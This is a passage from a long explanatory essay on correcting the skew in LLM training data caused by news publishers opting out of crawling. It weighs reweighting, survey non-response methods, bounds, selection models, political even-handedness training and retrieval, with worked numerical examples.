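The simplest methods follow a fixed rule. Proportional sampling draws from each source in proportion to its size, so it would leave the neutral outlets at 39.6%. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight, which would raise the neutral share to 50%. Temperature sampling falls between the two. It raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so with T = 2 the neutral share would be 44.7%. None of these rules would restore the original 60%, because they use only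 the sizes of the sources after the opt-outs.

Other methods learn the weights by training small models. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that gives more weight to sources on which a small model performs worst relative to a reference model. This could lower the weight of news if the small model already predicts news well, regardless of what opt-outs have removed.

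In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a method developed for OLMo 3. They train many small models on different mixtures of training data, fit a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. Their 52 tests cover mathematics, code and common-sense questions. Models with a billion parameters did about 12% better with the chosen mixtures than with proportional sampling, which is direct evidence that sampling weights affect what language models learn. Unlike the six earlier methods in their comparison, the method also limits how often training repeats a source.

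*Olmo 3* (2025) applies such weights to a full-sized corpus. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and divided each topic into 20 quality levels. They used each page at most about seven times. In one example, they discarded the lowest-rated 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. The resulting mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics and software.

A weight of 2.38 for neutral news is therefore modest by current standards. But OLMo 3 doesn't group text by an outlet's slant or factual rating, so its method can't correct a shift from neutral to right-leaning outlets within politics. The quality score can't substitute for this information, because the classifier that assigns it learned from examples such as chatbot conversations and simple explanations, not from ratings of accuracy in reporting.

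A developer could use the same methods to find the mixture that best trains a model to predict a balanced set of news articles. The methods can be adapted to different goals. When the OLMo 3 team changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the chosen mixture changed to suit them. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) chooses weights to bring one model closer to another, rather than to raise test scores. However, the balanced set would have to include articles from outlets that opted out. Otherwise it would have the same gaps as the training corpus, and a mixture could score well without correcting them.

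### Would weighting by crawl permission work?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could use data on which sites allow crawling to adjust their sampling and keep corpora representative. They present this as one possible approach but don't test it.

Reweighting is a practical way to correct the mix of outlets. Using the remaining articles from outlets with a high factual rating about 1.8 times each would restore those outlets' 2020 share of FineWeb, and studies of repeated training data suggest that this much repetition is safe.

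The developer would have to use the permissions for the crawler that collected the data. For FineWeb, that is CCBot rather than GPTBot, and its rules imply a weight of about 1.9 for reputable news sites. The rules must also match the date of collection, because weighting 2019 data by today's rules would overcount newspapers whose 2019 articles are still in the archive.

The proposal would also give each remaining outlet more influence whenever a similar one opts out. If four of ten equal-sized neutral outlets admit crawlers, each has a weight of 2.5. If one of the four then opts out, the weight of the other three rises to 3.3. An outlet that admitted crawlers in order to influence what models say, as the *Daily Wire* said it did, would gain from this.

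Crawl permissions can therefore help a developer correct the mix of outlets, but not differences in what similar outlets report.

### What should a developer check?

Reweighting works only if all the conditions in this table hold.

| Condition | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The target population is clear | A stated target, with the number of articles it should contain for each kind of outlet, subject and period |
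| The survival rates are correct | Counts of published and collected articles, including copies, licensed text and losses to filters |
| Articles are missing at random within each group | A comparison of articles from outlets that opted out with articles from similar outlets that didn't |
| Every group overlaps with the corpus | Several independent outlets in the corpus for each subject and period, not just for each type of outlet |
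| The weights are moderate | An effective sample size close to the number of articles, and no more than about two to four passes over any of them |
| The weights change the model as intended | Matched models trained with and without the weights, tested on withheld articles and again after post-training |

Small pilot models can help with the last two conditions, but only if they repeat text as often as the full run will. A pilot that uses a sixteenth of the training budget and the same set of news articles repeats each article a sixteenth as often, so weighting the articles heavily looks harmless. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Repetition Mismatch* by shrinking every source in proportion to the budget. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, this cut the pilot's error in estimating the best share of web text from 85 percentage points to 10.

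The missing-at-random condition is the hardest to check, but the archive allows a partial test. Most outlets that now opt out were still open to crawlers in 2022, so a developer can compare their articles from that year with those of similar outlets that never opted out. If the outlets that later opted out led with the cost of tax cuts more often, the developer should not expect the others to represent them now. If the two groups matched, that would support reweighting somewhat, but their coverage could have diverged since, and the test would apply only to the subjects compared.

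## What can be done when reweighting fails?

Reweighting can't correct the bias in the example of the auditors' finding. The neutral outlets withhold 58% of their articles, and only half of the rest report the finding, compared with 73.2% of everything they published. To get closer to the true figure, a developer has to obtain some of the withheld articles or make an assumption about them. Alternatively, the developer can leave the corpus as it is and change how the finished chatbot answers.

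### Can a developer sample the withheld articles?

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a remedy for surveys in 1946. As *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* describes it, the survey starts with a questionnaire sent by post. After a certain period, interviewers follow up a random sample of the people who haven't replied. Because chance alone decides whom they follow up, this sample represents everyone who didn't reply, whatever their reasons. The final estimate combines the two parts:

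estimate = (share who replied × their average) + (share who didn't × follow-up average)

Suppose the developer obtains a random 100 of the neutral outlets' 348 withheld articles, and 90 of them report the finding. The estimate is 0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 90% = 73.2%, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

A small follow-up sample can correct a very large survey. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states that drew about 53,000 replies, although only 27% of one group and 39% of the other responded. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to 1,300 people who hadn't replied, and more than 90% answered.

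The method assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample responds, but full response is now rare. If publishers released only half of the sampled articles, and 90% of those reported the finding, the developer would know nothing about 29% of the neutral outlets' output. The true share of that output reporting the finding could be anywhere from 47% to 76%.

A publisher might agree more readily to a smaller request, like the shorter questionnaire. The publisher could run the developer's classifier on its archive and return only the number of articles that report the finding. The developer could use these counts to calculate the content-based weights from the earlier example, 3.49 for remaining articles that report the finding and 1.28 for the others. This would correct the corpus without training on any withheld text, but only for the features the publisher had counted.

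Outlets with existing licences aren't a random sample, because developers choose which publishers to approach and publishers decide whether the price is high enough. Like the outlets that didn't opt out, they chose to take part. A small newspaper that was the only one to cover a hospital closure is unlikely to receive an offer. To use licensing as a follow-up survey, a developer would have to draw outlets at random from a full list before negotiating, then persuade nearly all of them to agree. Zhu recommends negotiating training and search rights separately so that prices can differ, which might bring in publishers that object to only one use.

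Research access could avoid these negotiations. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers can't opt out. A university could therefore measure the content of withheld articles even where a company isn't allowed to train on them. The Norwegian experiments with restricted newspapers show that such research is practical, but no one appears to have published a random follow-up sample of news from outlets that opted out.

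### How wrong could the estimate be?

Even without any withheld articles, the developer can calculate the limits of the true share. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive them for polls from a basic rule of probability:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

In the example, the only unknown is P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the share of withheld articles that report the finding. If none of them do, the true share for all the neutral outlets' articles is 0.42 × 50%, or 21%. If all of them do, it is 21% + 58%, or 79%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of articles withheld, so collecting more articles from outlets that are already open doesn't narrow it.

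If the developer needs a single figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, because it has the smallest worst-case error. Here the midpoint is 50%, and it could be wrong by up to 29 points.

These bounds are wide, but those for a typical poll are much wider. In the summer of 2024, a *New York Times*/Siena poll reached 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters it called. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The reported margin of sampling error was 2.8 points, but the same calculation puts Trump's true share between 0.7% and 99.4%.

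Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds. If the developer is confident that the withheld articles report an official audit at least as often as the available ones, the range shrinks to between 50% and 79%.

Bounds don't determine which text to train on, but the developer can use them to test whether the missing articles matter. The developer could train one small model with the neutral outlets' remaining articles weighted to match the 21% limit and another with them weighted to match 79%. In each case, one kind of article would have a weight of 1 and the other 3.76. This test is a proposal rather than an established practice, but if both models answered questions about the tax cut in the same way, the missing articles would be unlikely to matter for those questions.

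Sensitivity analysis is a less extreme approach. Let d be the difference between the share of withheld articles that report the finding and the share of available ones that do. The neutral outlets' true share is then

0.50 + 0.58d

Neutral outlets published 60% of the articles in the example. If 40% of the right-leaning outlets' articles report the finding, whether withheld or not, the share of all articles that report it is 0.46 + 0.348d.

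| Difference (d) | Withheld neutral articles that report the finding | All neutral articles | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 30% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.115 | 61.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 61.6% | 53.0% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 73.2% | 59.9% |

The reweighted figure, which assumes that d is zero, suggests that most articles don't mention the finding. That conclusion is wrong if d is more than about 0.115. Articles from before the opt-outs can suggest whether a difference that large is plausible. A past gap of 20 points in coverage of similar audits would make the reweighted figure unreliable, while a gap of 2 points would make the conclusion fairly safe.

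By the same calculation, Trump's lead in the *Times*/Siena poll would disappear if his support were only 4.5 points lower among people who didn't answer than among those who did.

### Can a model of the opt-out decision fill the gap?

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method that models the outcome and the selection together. For news, let Y be the proportion of an article that deals with the tax cut's cost, and X the outlet's known traits:

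Y = a + bX + u

The article is in the corpus if c + gX + v > 0

Here u and v stand for everything the developer can't observe. If investigative newspapers write more about the cost and also opt out more often, u and v are negatively correlated. The usual version of the method assumes that u and v jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average of u among the collected articles is then

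ρσ × φ(k) / Φ(k)

where ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and k is c + gX. Φ(k) is an article's probability of being in the corpus, and φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k. The fraction is larger when an article was less likely to be collected. It is 0.93 for the neutral outlets, which have a 42% chance, and 0.09 for the right-leaning ones, which have a 95.9% chance. By estimating how strongly Y varies with this fraction, the method separates the effect of selection from the effect of X.

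But neutral and right-leaning outlets also differ in their politics. If slant is the only known trait, the developer has only two averages, one for each group, to estimate three unknowns (a, b and ρσ). Adding more traits can produce an estimate, but that estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Bailey (2025) notes in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* that such models are known to perform poorly without a response instrument, a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think.

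Bailey proposes that pollsters create this instrument by randomly varying how they ask people to take part. In a 2019 survey of 3,573 Americans, half received political questions in the usual way, and 61% of them answered a question about voting. The others could first choose to discuss politics, sport, films or health, which cut the response rate to 22%.

If willingness to answer were unrelated to opinion, the answers in both halves would be the same on average. Bailey used the differences between them to estimate what the people who didn't respond thought:

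| Question | Conventional weighting | Estimate using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to vote | 75% | About 57% |
| White Midwesterners who approved of Trump | 43% | 58% |
| Republicans who supported the 2017 tax cuts | 64% | 48% |

Across all respondents, the method showed little sign that approval of Trump affected response. The turnout estimate is closer to the usual turnout in midterm elections, which supports the method, but the other two estimates had no official figure to be checked against. Estimates made with an instrument are also less precise, especially if the instrument only weakly affects response.

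Bailey also suggests looking at how eager people are to respond. If nonresponse is ignorable, average opinion is the same at every level of eagerness, as Bailey explained in a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2025). A developer could similarly compare 2022 articles from outlets that opted out in 2023, outlets that opted out in 2025 and outlets that never did. A steady trend across the three groups would suggest that eagerness to opt out is related to reporting.

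### Could platform defaults serve as an instrument?

An ideal instrument for news would be a default that a hosting company assigned at random. Suppose that a company turned on an opt-out by default for a randomly chosen half of the newspapers it hosts, and that 50% of the articles in each half report the auditors' finding.

| | Default off | Default on |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with the finding that reach the corpus | 50% | 20% |
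| Other articles that reach the corpus | 80% | 50% |
| All articles that reach the corpus | 65% | 35% |
| Share of collected articles that report the finding | 38% | 29% |

The developer can observe only the last two rows. Random assignment gives both halves the same true share, so the fall from 38% to 29% shows that articles with the finding are more likely to go missing. To calculate the true share, the developer must also assume that the default changes the odds of collection by the same factor for both kinds of article. Here it divides both odds by four, from 1 to 1/4 for articles with the finding and from 4 to 1 for the others. Under that assumption, only a true share of 50% fits the observed figures.

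The assumption would fail if investigative newspapers reversed the default setting while other newspapers kept it. Bailey warns that an instrument with this flaw can produce a worse estimate than ordinary weighting.

Vendors' defaults affect opt-outs. Lawenda found that a vendor's defaults reach 60% to 95% of its sites, and suggests treating changes to them as natural experiments. For example, the default that the shop platform Shoptet introduced in 2026 could help measure how opt-outs affect Czech and Slovak shopping text.

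It is much less useful for news, because large newspapers run their own websites. Small ones may use hosted platforms, but their reasons for choosing a platform could be related to their reporting. Comparing the same newspapers before and after a change avoids this problem, but the news itself also changes in the meantime.

Cloudflare offers a better opportunity because it serves many publishers and, in July 2025, began asking owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Researchers could compare newspapers that joined just before and just after the change. However, few established newspapers would have joined then. Lawenda also points out that network blocks leave no trace in the files that researchers usually collect.

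A developer could also create an instrument by offering randomly chosen publishers a higher licence fee. Bailey cites a similar polling experiment from 2022, in which *Times*/Siena offered randomly selected adults in Wisconsin $30 to respond. For publishers, the method would fail if the higher fee influenced wealthy investigative newspapers less than others. None of these instruments appears to have been tested on news withheld from training.

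### Could headlines reveal what the missing articles say?

A shadow variable is the reverse of an instrument. It is related to what an article says, but among articles with the same content from outlets with the same known traits, it is unrelated to whether an article is missing. The developer must be able to observe it for withheld articles too.

A headline could provide one, since headlines often appear in search results and links on other sites. Suppose a language model guesses from each headline whether the article reports the auditors' finding. On the neutral outlets' available articles, where the developer can check, it guesses yes for 80% of those that report the finding and 10% of those that don't. It also guesses yes for 73% of the withheld articles. If q is the share of withheld articles that really report the finding, then

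0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.73

which gives q = 90%. The model makes many mistakes, but the developer can correct for them if the error rates are the same for withheld articles. They might not be. A newspaper that sells subscriptions may leave the main finding out of its headlines to make people pay for the article, and such newspapers may also be more likely to opt out.

The model must also guess yes at different rates for the two kinds of article. If it guessed yes for 40% of both, its guesses would provide no information about q. When an outcome has many possible values, a single measurement often can't separate them all. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) therefore use language-model measurements to narrow the bounds instead of seeking an exact answer.

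The test used customer-service conversations in which some satisfaction ratings were missing. The measurements narrowed the bounds by about 89%. The conversations were real, but the experiment was partly simulated, and the language model could read the whole conversation. A headline contains much less information, so the improvement for news would probably be smaller.

### Does training for even-handedness help?

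Developers already try to correct political slant during post-training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its evaluation gives a model paired requests from opposing sides and compares the answers.

Fortune (2025) reported November 2025 results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic announced on 14 October 2026 that its Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models had scored 99%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that run. In the site's own test, two of the Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of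 36 pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) measures bias in individual answers. It reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models and that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That percentage covers all answers, including those about cooking or code, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

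A model can also score high while describing the two sides in different tones. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching prompts on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. They scored how evenly the models framed the two sides, which they call sentiment consistency. They also ran Anthropic's public test, which mainly measures whether a model helps both sides equally.

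| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before extra training | 82% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 98% | 61.5% |

The extra training used only about 1,000 prompts and rewarded helpful answers whose framing fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. This is good evidence that a small amount of post-training can reduce slant, whatever its source. But another language model did the scoring, and graders can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer hadn't engaged with the request.

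Post-training of this kind can't replace missing reporting. A chatbot could give the tax cut's cost and its promised growth equal space, in the same tone, without mentioning that auditors had found the cost to be twice the forecast. It would score well on even-handedness because neither side's answer contained the finding. Good scores could also discourage a developer from looking for gaps in the corpus. Those gaps might still affect tasks the evaluation leaves out, such as choosing which sources to trust.

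### Can a chatbot look up what it never learned?

Retrieval can supply facts missing from the training data. When someone asks a question, a chatbot with retrieval searches for current articles and uses them to write its answer. If one of the three newspapers that covered the hospital closure allows search crawlers, the chatbot can retrieve that paper's article without having trained on it. Commercial chatbots already use retrieval widely, mainly to keep answers current rather than to correct for opt-outs.

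Retrieval works because many publishers refuse training but allow search. Zhu found this difference to be largest among highly factual outlets. But many opt-outs cover both uses. Lawenda found that only 45% to 75% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany were limited to training. The new shared training opt-out will also cover retrieval by Gemini.

The articles available for retrieval can therefore also be skewed, as Zhou and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Retrieval could then reintroduce the imbalance the developer tried to remove from the training corpus.

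Retrieval also helps only when the chatbot searches for the right thing. Someone who asks directly whether the hospital has closed will probably get the correct answer, but a summary of the region's health services may omit the closure. If neither the request nor the training data mentioned the closure, the model is unlikely to search for it. The model's training also influences which results it uses and how it summarises them.

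### Who chooses the target?

Every remedy that changes a model's answers needs a standard for what those answers should be. Developers mostly set that standard themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges that its framework reflects its own definitions and was designed mainly for English and the United States. Governments also exert pressure. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of the American government, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it wasn't clear how companies could comply.

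Phan and colleagues defined the middle in their training using left-leaning and right-leaning examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that if those examples were skewed, the trained model would treat the skew as balance. They add that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and suggest aiming instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate and then recommend policy.

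Neither standard is obviously right for the auditors' finding. A midpoint between articles that report the finding and articles that don't would be a poor guide to whether a chatbot should mention it. If the audit is sound, an answer about the tax cut's cost should include the finding, even if many outlets left it out. A target based on the share of coverage makes more sense for deciding what to emphasize, such as whether to begin with cost or growth.

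### Does the remedy respect the refusal?

Bounds and sensitivity analysis use no withheld text, so they don't conflict with an opt-out. Licensed follow-up samples require the publisher's consent, while research access doesn't. But measuring what articles say is a much more limited use than training a commercial model on them. Retrieval is consistent with a publisher's choice if the company obeys the rules for search crawlers and doesn't later train on the pages it fetched.

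Shadow variables are harder to judge, because a publisher that shows its headlines in search results may not have expected a developer to use them to infer what its articles say. The method doesn't copy any of the articles, but it lets the developer compensate for not having them.

An effective remedy could also weaken publishers' bargaining position. Many newspapers opt out because they want payment, and they can ask for more if models are noticeably worse without their reporting. If a developer can correct the skew using counts, headlines or articles from other outlets, it has less reason to pay the newspaper whose reporting is missing.
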